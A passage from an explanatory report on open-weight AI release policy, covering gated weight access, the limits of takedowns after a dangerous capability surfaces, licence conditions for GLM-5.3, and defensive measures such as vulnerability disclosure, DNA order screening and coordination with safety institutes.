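In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel suggest that developers of the most advanced models could instead let only verified users download the weights, for approved purposes. A hospital could then run the model offline. But the developer would have to trust every approved user to keep the file secure, since one leak would have the same effect as a public release.

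### If danger appears after release

Suppose the developer publishes Egret after all, and six months later someone builds an agent that finishes nine attacks out of ten. The developer can delete the file from its own page and ask Hugging Face and other platforms to remove copies. This slows new downloads but doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and linked to 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. Someone would have to remove each of these versions separately.

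Tse and colleagues say that the response must then shift to the wider ecosystem. Platforms can check the identity of people who download altered versions. Developers can look for dangerous versions in public repositories and share warnings and incident reports with other companies. They can also watch for misuse of their own hosted models, which may show what people are doing with the downloaded ones. These measures won't reveal what a careful attacker does on a private machine.

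A licence can restrict large companies that host the model for others, but a criminal group running its own copy can ignore the terms. ilsoftware.it reports that GLM-5.3's licence requires some hosting businesses above a revenue limit to pass a Z.AI security review. Cornelißen also says the licence isn't an ordinary MIT License, which would have no such condition, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes it as one.

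The most effective measures protect the targets. For hacking, the developer should privately warn software owners about the flaws Egret can exploit, help fix them, and give defenders free access to the strongest hosted models. For biology, governments can tighten screening of DNA orders and alert public health laboratories. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that AI safety institutes exchange information with specialist bodies, such as the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The developer should agree on contacts and responsibilities with these groups before it uploads the weights, because attackers may already have the model when the warning comes. It should also suspend the release of any successor until it understands why its tests missed the danger.
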